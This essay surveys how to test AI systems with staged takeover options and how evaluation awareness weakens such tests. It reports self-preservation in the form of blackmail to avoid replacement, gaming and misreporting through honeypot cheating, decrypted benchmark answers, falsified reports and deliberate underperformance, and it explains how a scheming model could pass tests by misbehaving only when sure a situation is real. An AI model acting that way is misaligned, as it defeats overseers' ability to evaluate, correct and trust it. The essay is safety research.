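# Testing AI behaviour with fake takeover options the model cannot tell from real ones

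## Why real takeover options cannot be used as tests

A takeover option is a situation in which an AI system could, with some real chance of success, escape human control or seize power. A system has a modest takeover option if it finds a way to copy itself to an outside server where its developer can no longer switch it off, and an extreme one if it could overpower every institution able to stop it. Before releasing a system, developers want to know whether it would take such an option, but they cannot safely find out by offering it a real one. They can instead stage a fake option that looks real but cannot lead to harm. However, a system that recognises the fake may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that testers treat telling fakes from real options as a skill, measure how good the system is at it, and use what they learn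 to build fakes the system cannot detect.

The proposal addresses a narrower worry than most worries about AI, which Carlsmith (2025), in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, splits into two claims: that AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and that they might be motivated to do so once they can. The proposal concerns how bad things would be if the first claim were true, which even someone who doubts that claim can ask. "Motivation" here means the criteria by which a system ranks its options, and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Those criteria might favour seizing power because power helps with a very wide range of goals, though not all of them. Running for president doesn't help a person who wants a cup of coffee in the next five minutes, and a takeover would likewise not help an AI system whose goals were similarly modest and short-term.

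### What a real test would involve

The direct experiment would be to give the system a real takeover option and watch what it does. If it accepts, the testers have lost control of it, perhaps for good. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody can watch an AI disempower humanity and then say "Oops, rewind, retrain." Engineers usually learn a great deal from failures, but this failure would leave them unable to apply what they learned.

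Whether the risk of an irreversible failure rules out an experiment depends on how likely that failure is. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) gives the example of a sip from a new bottle of water. If the water is poisoned, the drinker dies and cannot learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely failure is when it depends on an AI's motivations. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better than human system, trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks, would be performing well in training in substantial part to gain power later. This is one person's subjective probability, and it concerns the system's plans, which it might never carry out. But the experiment would be indefensible even if the probability were a tenth of that.

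Even if the system refused the option, developers would also learn less than they might hope. A system with bad motives may turn down a real takeover option because it expects a better one later, as Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025). A refusal is also evidence about only one system facing one option, and developers will go on to build more capable systems that face other options.

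Adding safeguards does not make a real takeover option usable as a test. If the safeguards would reliably stop any attempt to use the option, the attempt never had a real chance of success, so the option was by definition a fake. If they would not, the objection to the experiment stands. Every acceptable test of takeover behaviour therefore uses a fake option, and always differs in at least one way from the real situation it represents. This difference, the safe-to-dangerous shift, exists because tests must be harmless, while harm is possible in some deployments.

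One way to avoid the problem would be never to let an AI system have a takeover option. Carlsmith thinks this is worth trying for any single system, but he is less hopeful about groups. If people come to depend on advanced AI agents to defend their networks and supervise other AI agents, those agents may together have a takeover option that none of them has alone. Safety would then depend partly on what the agents choose to do.

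### Generalization without room for mistakes

Carlsmith calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system an option for catastrophic misbehaviour with a real chance of success, and safe if it does not. "Input" here means the system's whole situation, including its history and the actions open to it. Both kinds of input can occur before or after release, since a training environment with a security hole may contain a takeover option and a closely supervised deployment may contain none. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, and they must use the results to predict behaviour on dangerous inputs correctly the first time it matters.

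Predicting behaviour in an untested situation is sometimes quite easy. Most people are confident that their best friend would not shoot them, though the friend has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first real attempt, after many trials in conditions that resembled parts of the task. Carlsmith also gives a deliberately silly example. Suppose developers want an AI system never to press a button that would give it more computing power, but have never tested it in conversation with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can train it on other conversations, leaving out fans of several rival teams, and then check that it does not press the button with those fans either. If it doesn't, they have strong reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, because they have already studied how it behaves when the conversation moves from one team's fans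 to another's.

A real takeover option offers the system power that no safe input does, and that power is what is supposed to tempt it. Worse, the system may be working against its developers' attempts to predict its behaviour. Suppose developers train it on one set of safe inputs, A, see that its good behaviour carries over to another safe set, B, and infer that it will carry over to a dangerous set, C. For most machine-learning systems, that would be reasonable evidence. But a system that knows A and B are the sets its developers can safely test, and that wants to reach C, has a reason to behave well on A and B whatever it intends to do on C. Its behaviour on B is then much weaker evidence of what it will do on C.

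Scheming means behaving well during testing as part of a plan to gain power later. A politician does something similar when he pretends to care about every voter's favourite issue until the election is over. An AI system would be scheming if it reported every security flaw it found during testing in order to earn wider access after release, when it planned to hide a flaw and exploit it.

Scheming is harder to catch than some other kinds of bad motivation. A system that cares only about scoring well on its current task will often misbehave openly in a safe test that rewards misbehaviour, so testers can expose it by honestly offering it such a reward. A schemer expects to benefit after the test, so rewards within the test may not tempt it. To expose it, testers have to present an opportunity that it believes is real, or at least cannot dismiss as fake.

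Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. For example, a model might read an e-mail from the head of an implausible company and remark in its written reasoning that the scenario looks artificial. Such a model need not be scheming, but its awareness can still spoil the measurement. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the error can go either way, since a model may behave well because it is under test or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

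Models already recognise many ordinary tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a paper with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, describes evaluation awareness as a core obstacle to testing whether models behave as intended. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, showed signs of evaluation awareness roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was in a test. None of this evidence involved a convincing takeover option, but it does suggest that testers should not assume their staging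 goes unnoticed.

### Two conditions on the fakes

Carlsmith's 2024 proposal is that fake takeover options could stand in for real ones if testers meet two conditions. They must be able to try the model on a wide enough range of fakes, and they must be justifiably confident that it cannot tell those fakes from real options. Good behaviour on the fakes would then be strong evidence that the model would behave well on a real option.

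The reasoning is short. A model can act only on the information it has. If nothing in that information separates a fake from a real option, the model has no way to carry out a plan of refusing the fakes and accepting the real ones. Whatever policy it follows, it follows on both. (A policy of misbehaving rarely and at random is a complication, since a handful of tests could easily miss it.)

Tests need range because takeover options come in many forms. A model might refuse to copy itself out of a data centre yet accept another AI system's invitation to join in sabotage, and testing the first behaviour would tell developers nothing about the second. Carlsmith notes that a system has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every imaginable one. This narrows the range that tests must cover, but developers have to foresee which inputs the system will meet.

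The most important word in the other condition is "justifiably". The testers need some independent evidence of what the model can detect, because a scenario's ability to convince its writers is poor evidence of what the model notices, and a model that doesn't voice its suspicions looks the same from outside as one that has none.

Fake options may have some value even where testers cannot fully meet these conditions. Carlsmith observed in 2023 that a schemer must keep checking for chances to escape or defect, and that this reasoning may reduce its performance in training. Developers might reduce it further by making real opportunities harder to tell from traps. This benefit is much weaker than that of a test that reveals what the model would do.

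### Discrimination as a capability

Carlsmith argues that testers can become confident that a model cannot tell fake options from real ones, because this skill, discrimination, is a capability they can test safely. Directly testing whether a model would choose to seize power is dangerous. To test discrimination, they can collect staged and genuine situations, all of them harmless, remove the labels, and have the model sort them. Since they know where each item came from, they can mark the answers. Carlsmith repeats the point in 2025, calling this an ability that developers can "plausibly test extensively in a variety of safe environments".

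The test is informative only if the model tries. Getting a model to show the full extent of an ability is called elicitation, and the main obstacle to it here is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it did without that warning, and it stated in its written reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, so the experiment is better evidence that models can sandbag than that they do so unprompted. But a schemer would have its own motive to sandbag on a test of whether it can tell fake options from real ones, because a low score would persuade the testers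 that their fakes were working. Carlsmith therefore claims only that testers can get a fairly clear idea of which fakes the model can spot if elicitation succeeds on safe tasks with checkable answers.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a gap remains even then, because the examination cannot give the model a real takeover option. Testers might come close by showing the model a button that supposedly hands over control of the world and asking whether it is real, without letting the model press it. But a model that cannot press the button still faces a safe input. Testers have to infer that a model which fails to distinguish harmless fakes from harmless real situations would also fail to distinguish a fake takeover option from a real one. A real option might carry some clue that appears nowhere in the harmless material. Testers therefore still have to generalize from safe inputs to dangerous ones,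 but about what the model can perceive rather than what it wants. This is probably easier to study, since they can check a model's perception against known answers and have no such answers for its motives.

Telling real options from fake ones may also involve more than one capability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. If that is right, one low score is not enough to show that a model "cannot tell". Testers would have to say which kind of recognition they tested and argue that a model would use that kind on a takeover option.

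### The method in order

Put together, the proposal has four stages.

1. Testers measure how well the model separates staged from genuine situations, using harmless material and enough elicitation for the score to reflect its real ability.
2. They build fake takeover options without the clues the model relied on, and measure again, until it does no better than guessing.
3. They run the model on a wide range of these fakes and record what it does.
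4. They interpret the record, asking how far it supports a prediction about real options.

The work may well stall at the second stage. Testers could find that the model spots every fake they can make. They would then have no valid test of this kind, but they would know to put little weight on the model's good behaviour in the tests they have.

In the 2025 essay, where he calls the fakes "fake rogue options", Carlsmith grants that if such techniques worked in full generality, they could do a lot to solve the whole problem of generalization without room for mistakes. But he writes, "I don't think we can count on fake rogue options". The classic objection is that trying to fool an AI system smarter than oneself will fail, and he adds that some fakes may be harder to make than to spot, even for a tester as intelligent as the system. He also warns that detecting a schemer doesn't fix it, since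 further training may only teach the system to hide its scheming better. He still expects successful fakes to make a big difference where they are possible, alongside other study of how AI systems behave and tools for reading their internal workings. The method has its best chance with systems that are not yet smarter than the people testing them, because the objection from superior intelligence has less force there.

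## How recognising a test changes what a model does

A model that recognises a test spoils the result only if it then acts differently. It may do so for several reasons, which distort the result in different ways.

The most worrying reason is concealment. Scheming is the extreme case, but a model can also sandbag without any larger plan.

A model may instead try to give the answer it thinks the tester wants. Models learn to work out the purpose of a request, and the purpose may be to see whether they refuse. Answering this way involves no plan for later, but it can still make the result misleading, in a direction that depends on what the model thinks the tester wants.

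A model may also take the scenario for fiction and see no harm in threatening people it thinks don't exist. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, noted in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. We can't tell from such a remark what the model will do next, or why.

When a model refuses a fake takeover option, its reason for refusing matters a great deal. A schemer that refuses because it recognises the fake is dangerous. A model that refuses because the right answer is obvious may or may not be dangerous, since nobody has seen what it does when the right answer is less obvious.

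### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 as an e-mail agent at a fictional company. From the e-mails, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it later that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers had ruled out milder responses by writing that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the board in time. When the model was also given a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, it blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. With the threat of replacement alone, it did so in 86.

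Researchers added a notice to the prompt telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should work out which before going on. Over 500 runs, the model wrote that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it had called real (about 59 of 107) and in 6.5% of those it had called an evaluation (about 21 of 324).

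Opus 4 blackmailed about eight times as often when it wrote that the situation was real as when it wrote that it was an evaluation, but the experiment does not show that the belief caused the difference. All 500 runs used the same notice, and the researchers grouped them by what the model wrote rather than assigning it a belief. Chance variation between runs may have affected both what the model wrote and what it did. For example, reading the e-mails sceptically in one run could produce both suspicion and restraint without either causing the other. Causation could also run the other way, if a model already leaning towards blackmail tends to write that the situation is real because only then is the blackmail worth attempting. Anthropic itself notes that what the model writes is not the same as what it believes, and says it cannot be sure of any of its conclusions from the comparison.

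Comparing all the runs with the notice to all those without it is a cruder use of the same data, but it gives stronger evidence because the researchers chose which prompts carried the notice. With the notice, the model blackmailed in fewer than 30% of runs, even counting every run in which it gave no verdict as blackmail. Without it, the rate was at least 86%. So if the prompts were otherwise alike, just raising the possibility of a test greatly reduced blackmail. Anthropic suggests that the model assumes its situation is real unless something makes it wonder.

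The scenario was very contrived, and critics have complained that nobody explained how anything like it would happen in reality. Anthropic conceded that its prompts put the important facts side by side, and compared the effect to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown on stage must go off. But if the model was just finishing the story, it would probably have blackmailed more often in the runs where it called the scenario artificial, and it did so much less often. Perhaps the model treated an "evaluation" more like an ethics exam than a piece of fiction.

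### Changing the cue and watching the result

To find out whether recognition itself changes behaviour, researchers have to alter it and hold everything else fixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes two attempts by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, working with OpenAI. When the researchers deleted the model's remarks that it might be in a test from its written reasoning, covert misbehaviour became more common. Inserting such remarks, taken from the model's other transcripts, into reasoning that had none made it less common.

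This is much better evidence of causation than the blackmail comparison, although neither change altered the outcome every time. Hobbhahn guesses that the model weighs several things at once, or that deleting a remark doesn't remove recognition the model never wrote down. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suppressed internal features associated with fakeness, also suggest that recognising a test affects what the model does.

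peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, altered the prompt instead. The setting was a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. A single added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. The line is also about as conspicuous as a cue can be, and it hints at what the tester hopes to see, so a model that was only trying to oblige might have responded in the same way.

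The rest of peralice's findings are harder to explain by obligingness alone. In most honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs. Across the whole set it cheated in about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and it seemed to misreport its work and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer who had looked only at the honeypots would have thought Fable 5.2 far more honest than it was. Some of the cheating in the honeypots was also easy to miss, because the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged those runs by mistake.

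A larger experiment on refusals, in which an independent researcher collected 32,000 runs from six leading or nearly leading models, gave a weaker result. Whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use predicted shifts in how often the models refused. But when the researcher inserted test-like clauses one at a time, no single clause had an effect that survived correction for the number of clauses tried, which guards against flukes. The results were compatible with several small effects adding up. The prompt's wording also predicted refusals more reliably than whether the model mentioned a test in its reasoning. The researcher presents these findings only as correlations, but they suggest that counting a model's remarks can miss much of what a test-like prompt does.

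### Ability tests and safety tests

A model that suspects it is being tested will usually also have some idea of what the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes a model's suspicion that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions from its suspicion that the user is testing its safety limits. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on a set of requests called FORTRESS. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it suspected a test of ability than when it suspected a test of safety, depending on how the researchers steered it.

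The researchers then checked whether suspicion caused the change in compliance. They took runs in which the model had voiced no suspicion, wrote a new opening for its reasoning, and let it continue. Ten of the eleven openings moved compliance in the predicted direction. A model that tries to give each examiner the right sort of answer would be expected to behave this way, even without a hidden plan. The result also creates a problem for testers who try to suppress evaluation awareness as if it were a single quantity. They could reduce the total by removing mostly suspicions that the test measures ability, while leaving in place the suspicions that make the model refuse.

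A model that suspects its ability is being tested can cheat rather than merely comply. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers instead of finding them, which inflated its score. In safety research, recognising a test may lower scores instead. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models performed worse on tests that seemed to concern safety than on tests that seemed to concern ability.

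Brazilek and Ornament also describe how a model with hidden aims could pass tests without recognising them. It could behave well by default, assuming that any situation might be a test, and misbehave only when it is sure that the situation is real. Removing the signs of a test would not be enough to expose such a model, because the test would also need whatever signs convince the model that a situation is real.

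### Metagaming

In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, uses the word for a model's reasoning about how people will score or monitor it when that isn't part of the scenario. One model, told not to use code for some calculations, considered using it anyway, but decided to obey after reasoning that someone might inspect its actions. In a coding task, the same model reasoned about whether hidden tests would reveal how it had got round the requirements.

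Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the scorer rewards. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone may be watching could refuse a fake takeover option it believes is real, then accept a real one that seems unmonitored. A convincing fake may therefore also have to look unobserved. This is an inference from how metagaming works, since the experiments offered no takeover options.

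Metagaming did not always improve behaviour, even when it became common. In one test, the model answers a private survey that will be used to determine what powers it gets later, then must give a copy to a safety board that rejects answers it finds too power-seeking. The test measures whether the model falsifies the copy. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the model through a stretch of the training that produced OpenAI's o3, and found that it reasoned more and more about oversight and what would earn a reward. Its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated and ended close to where it began. In many of their other tests, misbehaviour stayed high or rose while the model metagamed a great deal. So a high rate of metagaming does not by itself show that a test has made the model look better than it is.

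Incentives had a clearer effect. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In another, they told it that scoring below the threshold would. Over training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform. By the time OpenAI released o3, the share of runs in that version with metagaming had risen from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. Nobody had given the model a goal, and its reasoning suggested that it was at least partly trying to avoid the consequences for its deployment or abilities. Of the results described here, this deliberate underperformance comes closest to concealment, though it happened in a small minority of runs and the testers had told the model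 what a high score would lead to.

### How often models notice

Verbalised awareness, meaning recognition of a test that the model states in its answer or written reasoning, is the easiest kind to count. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer honesty about what was happening. Apollo first saw spontaneous remarks like this in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in 1 or 2% of cases. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a reference page with machine-written summaries, gives much higher figures for later models, 22% for Opus 4.1 and 58% for Sonnet 4.5, but doesn't name who measured them. Apollo found so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

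Even a lower rate is a problem for testers. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of runs if a model voices suspicion in 20% of them. The rate depends as much on the tests as on the model. In Anthropic's own audits, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion only 10 to 15% of the time. The rate also depends on how a model tends to phrase its answers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6, but according to a page of notes also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a new way of wording them.

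Models also recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview using probes, which are simple classifiers that detect what a model represents internally. It found signs of this awareness in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audit, and the model had not mentioned it in most of them. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

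The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

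These figures count only awareness that seems to have affected the model's behaviour, so they are more worrying than a count of remarks about being tested. But cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge's opinion that the model's reading of the situation is connected to its choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one and observes the other. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

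OpenAI reports metagaming instead. According to Forkast, its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a higher rate of verbalised metagaming than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested the later GPT-6 Astra on a honeypot built from hard hacking exercises, with an extra prize hidden in the test infrastructure. Sol went after the prize in most runs, while Astra never did. The critical post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Astra also left the prize alone in the remaining runs, which could mean that it was restrained for good reasons or that it recognised the trap without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a revision made six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

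Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding work. The model did not show awareness of being in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

### Why awareness rises when nobody rewards it

During the stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model remarked that it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although developers do not set out to reward such remarks. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to high scores, on tasks that exercise ability. It included no alignment tests, and OpenAI had not yet begun the model's safety training.

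The likely explanation is that all these tasks have a grader. Working out what the grader checks tends to raise the score on any task, so training can strengthen that kind of reasoning even when it rewards only the result. The habit then carries over to alignment tests, where the model looks for whatever is judging it. Consistent with this, the model came to reason explicitly about "reward" in more and more settings, and it regularly searched its files for the script that would score it, under names such as "grader.py". Longer reasoning does not explain the change, since metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

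Discarding training examples that contain evaluation awareness does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Apollo and OpenAI did this when they trained a model against scheming, and its evaluation awareness still rose over a short training run. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 ended at a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's despite a different training procedure. Hobbhahn concludes that any developer who trains modern models by reinforcement learning should expect the same. Results from China fit that prediction. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. Chow says that awareness among Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

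Safety training can make a model more likely to recognise a test. Some of the alignment training that Apollo and OpenAI gave o3 at least doubled its evaluation awareness. During Sonnet 4.5's later training, its rate of verbalised awareness on one set of honeypots rose from 20% to 80%, and Anthropic noted that these honeypots were very similar to ones it had used in that training. Training on staged temptations may teach a model to recognise them.

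Models may also have read about their tests. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers remove descriptions of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, but gives examples of what models now know, such as Mythos 5.2 reasoning in detail about how one training algorithm reinforces different behaviours.

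Developers could also penalise the remarks directly, but a model might respond by no longer writing them down. This may already have happened to some extent with o3, in a test of whether it would falsify a log to hide readings above a limit. Between the end of the ability training and the model's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its reasoning about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on ways to tell these apart, and they are using models' remarks to check other methods of detection while models still make them.

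## How alike fake and real options must be for a test to be valid

The remedies covered in the survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* include the common advice to make tests look more like real use. But a fake takeover option always differs from a real one in some way, so testers need to know how much difference they can tolerate. They can work this out with a short mathematical argument, which uses the model's ability to tell fake options from real ones to set a limit on how much worse it could behave on the real ones.

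### The advantage bound

Suppose a detector labels each option "real" or "fake". Its advantage is the share of real options it labels real minus the share of fake options it labels real. A detector that labels 70% of real options and 25% of fake ones as real has an advantage of 0.45. A detector that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and so does one that labels everything real.

A model that misbehaves on some inputs and not on others is also sorting them, whether or not it has any thought of doing so. Treat each act of misbehaviour as a call of "real". Let r be the model's rate of misbehaviour on real options and f its rate on fakes. As a detector, its behaviour calls a share r of the real options real and a share f of the fakes, so its advantage is r − f. If A is the best advantage the model can achieve by any means, r − f cannot be larger than A, and therefore

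r ≤ f + A.

Treating good behaviour as a guess of "real" gives f ≤ r + A in the same way, so the two rates differ by at most A. The argument still holds if the model misbehaves at random, because a detector can also make random guesses.

Suppose the model's true rate of misbehaviour on fakes is at most 0.3% (which takes many tests to establish) and its best advantage is 0.02. Then it misbehaves on at most 2.3% of real options, and the advantage accounts for 2 percentage points of that bound. More testing might lower the 0.3%, but even a model that never misbehaved on a fake could misbehave on 2% of real options, and only better fakes would lower that figure. A rate of 2.3% may still be too high. A model that met 100 real options, with an independent 2.3% chance of misbehaving on each, would have about a 90% chance of misbehaving at least once.

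In statistics, the best advantage a detector could achieve by using every difference between two collections of inputs is their total variation distance. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) defines this as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two collections give to the same set of outcomes. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to telling machine-written text from human writing. By Le Cam's lemma, a detector's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to at least 1 minus this distance. A model that cannot use every difference will have a smaller A, and the bound should use that smaller value because the model's behaviour can depend only on distinctions it can make.

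Santos-Grueiro (2026) derives a related bound in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*. The gap in average harm between testing and deployment is at most B√(2I), where B is the greatest possible harm and I, the mutual information, measures how much an input reveals about which setting it came from. This bound can be much looser than the advantage bound. If the two settings are equally common, and 2% of the inputs in each reveal their setting while the rest are identical across settings, the advantage bound allows a gap of 2 percentage points in the rate of misbehaviour, while Santos-Grueiro's allows about 17. Santos-Grueiro also acknowledges that I is generally intractable to compute for long interactions.

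### Conditions for the bound to hold

Testers must count the same actions as misbehaviour on fake and real options. Santos-Grueiro's definitions let the harm of an action depend on the setting, but the proof works only if the harm is the same in every setting. For example, if a model copies its own weights to an outside server during a test, testers must count that as misbehaviour even though the server is a dummy. The model that faces the real options must also be the one that was tested. If developers train it further after testing, the old value of f describes only the earlier version.

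The real options in the formula are the ones this model will meet in use, and testers can get those wrong even when their fakes are convincing. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this "eval-deployment mismatch" and gives the example of a model asked, in a test, to design a company's security infrastructure. The model believes the job is real, but its developers then use it in a different cybersecurity role, where it behaves differently. The inputs in the two roles look different, so A is large, and the test puts only a weak bound on what the model will do in its actual job.

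The bound holds regardless of why behaviour varies. Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) separates incidental dependence on signs of a test, a kind of fragility, from strategic dependence, where the model pursues different aims in different settings. The two look the same within the test. A model that gets careless in long, untidy conversations, and meets real options mostly in such conversations, could misbehave more often on real options without suspecting anything about the fakes, and A covers this case too.

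If the model can tell every fake option from every real one, A is 1 and the bound is uninformative. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* likewise concludes that when a model's behaviour can depend on signs of evaluation, no finite set of behavioural tests can show that it is aligned rather than conditionally compliant. The paper shows that such a model can exist by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small openly available model, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the prompt only implied one. Because this behaviour was trained in deliberately, the example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

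An "input" also has to include everything the model knows by the time it acts, because weak clues add up. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that one social media post may not reveal whether a person or a machine wrote it, but a large collection of posts from the same account usually will. Suppose each clue in a long task points to "real" 51% of the time on real options and 49% of the time on fakes. One clue gives an advantage of 0.02, and 2,500 independent clues give about 0.68. Few tasks would supply that many independent clues, but an agent that works for days reads many file names, dates and messages. Measuring the advantage on single messages could therefore greatly underestimate it for the whole task.

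An agent can also look for clues, for example by sending a message to an outside address and seeing whether a plausible reply comes back. A detector that only reads finished transcripts cannot do this, so its advantage may be lower than the agent's. For the bound to apply to such an agent, A must be the best advantage the agent could achieve by both reading and investigating.

### What AUC leaves open

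Researchers often report a different score, AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random test as more test-like than a random real input. AUC measures how well the detector ranks inputs, while the advantage depends on the cutoff it uses to call an input fake, so one score can't be calculated from the other.

AUC and the advantage can both be read from a graph with the share of fakes called real on the horizontal axis and the share of real options called real on the vertical axis. Each cut-off gives one point, and together the points form a curve. Guessing gives the diagonal. AUC is the area under the curve, and the advantage is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal. If the advantage is A, the area is at most 1/2 + A − A²/2 for any detector. A best-possible detector's curve is also concave, so it lies on or above the two straight lines that join the point farthest above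 the diagonal to the diagonal's ends. Its area is therefore at least 1/2 + A/2.

If the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.83, these limits mean its advantage is between about 0.42 and 0.66. Two invented cases illustrate the ends of that range.

- **A single clue.** A certain detail appears in 83% of real options and 17% of fakes, and nothing else distinguishes them. The advantage is 0.66.
- **Giveaways.** About 42% of real options are unmistakably real, about 42% of fakes are unmistakably fake, and the rest are identical. The advantage is about 0.42.

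An AUC of 0.83 therefore cannot guarantee a low rate of misbehaviour. To guarantee an advantage of 0.02 or less from AUC alone, testers would need the best possible detector to score at most 0.51. If the detector they measured is not the best possible, the model might have a better way of telling the inputs apart, so its advantage could exceed even the upper end of the range.

### Rare marks and average scores

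A low AUC can be misleading too. Suppose that 1 real option in 10,000 has a mark that no fake has, and that the others are indistinguishable from the fakes. The mark might be a reference to an event that happened after the testers wrote their last scenario. A detector that looks for the mark has an advantage of 0.0001 and an AUC of 0.50005, which no practical experiment would distinguish from guessing. Yet a model could behave perfectly on every fake and misbehave on every marked option, and the testers would have no evidence about how it behaves on the marked ones.

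The advantage bound still holds here, because it allows an average misbehaviour rate of 0.01%, which is exactly the rate such a model would show. But a low average gives little assurance if one case is enough for a catastrophe. Among 10,000 independent real options, the chance that at least one has the mark is about 63%.

Privacy researchers ran into the same difficulty with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious threat to some people and the second is practically useless.

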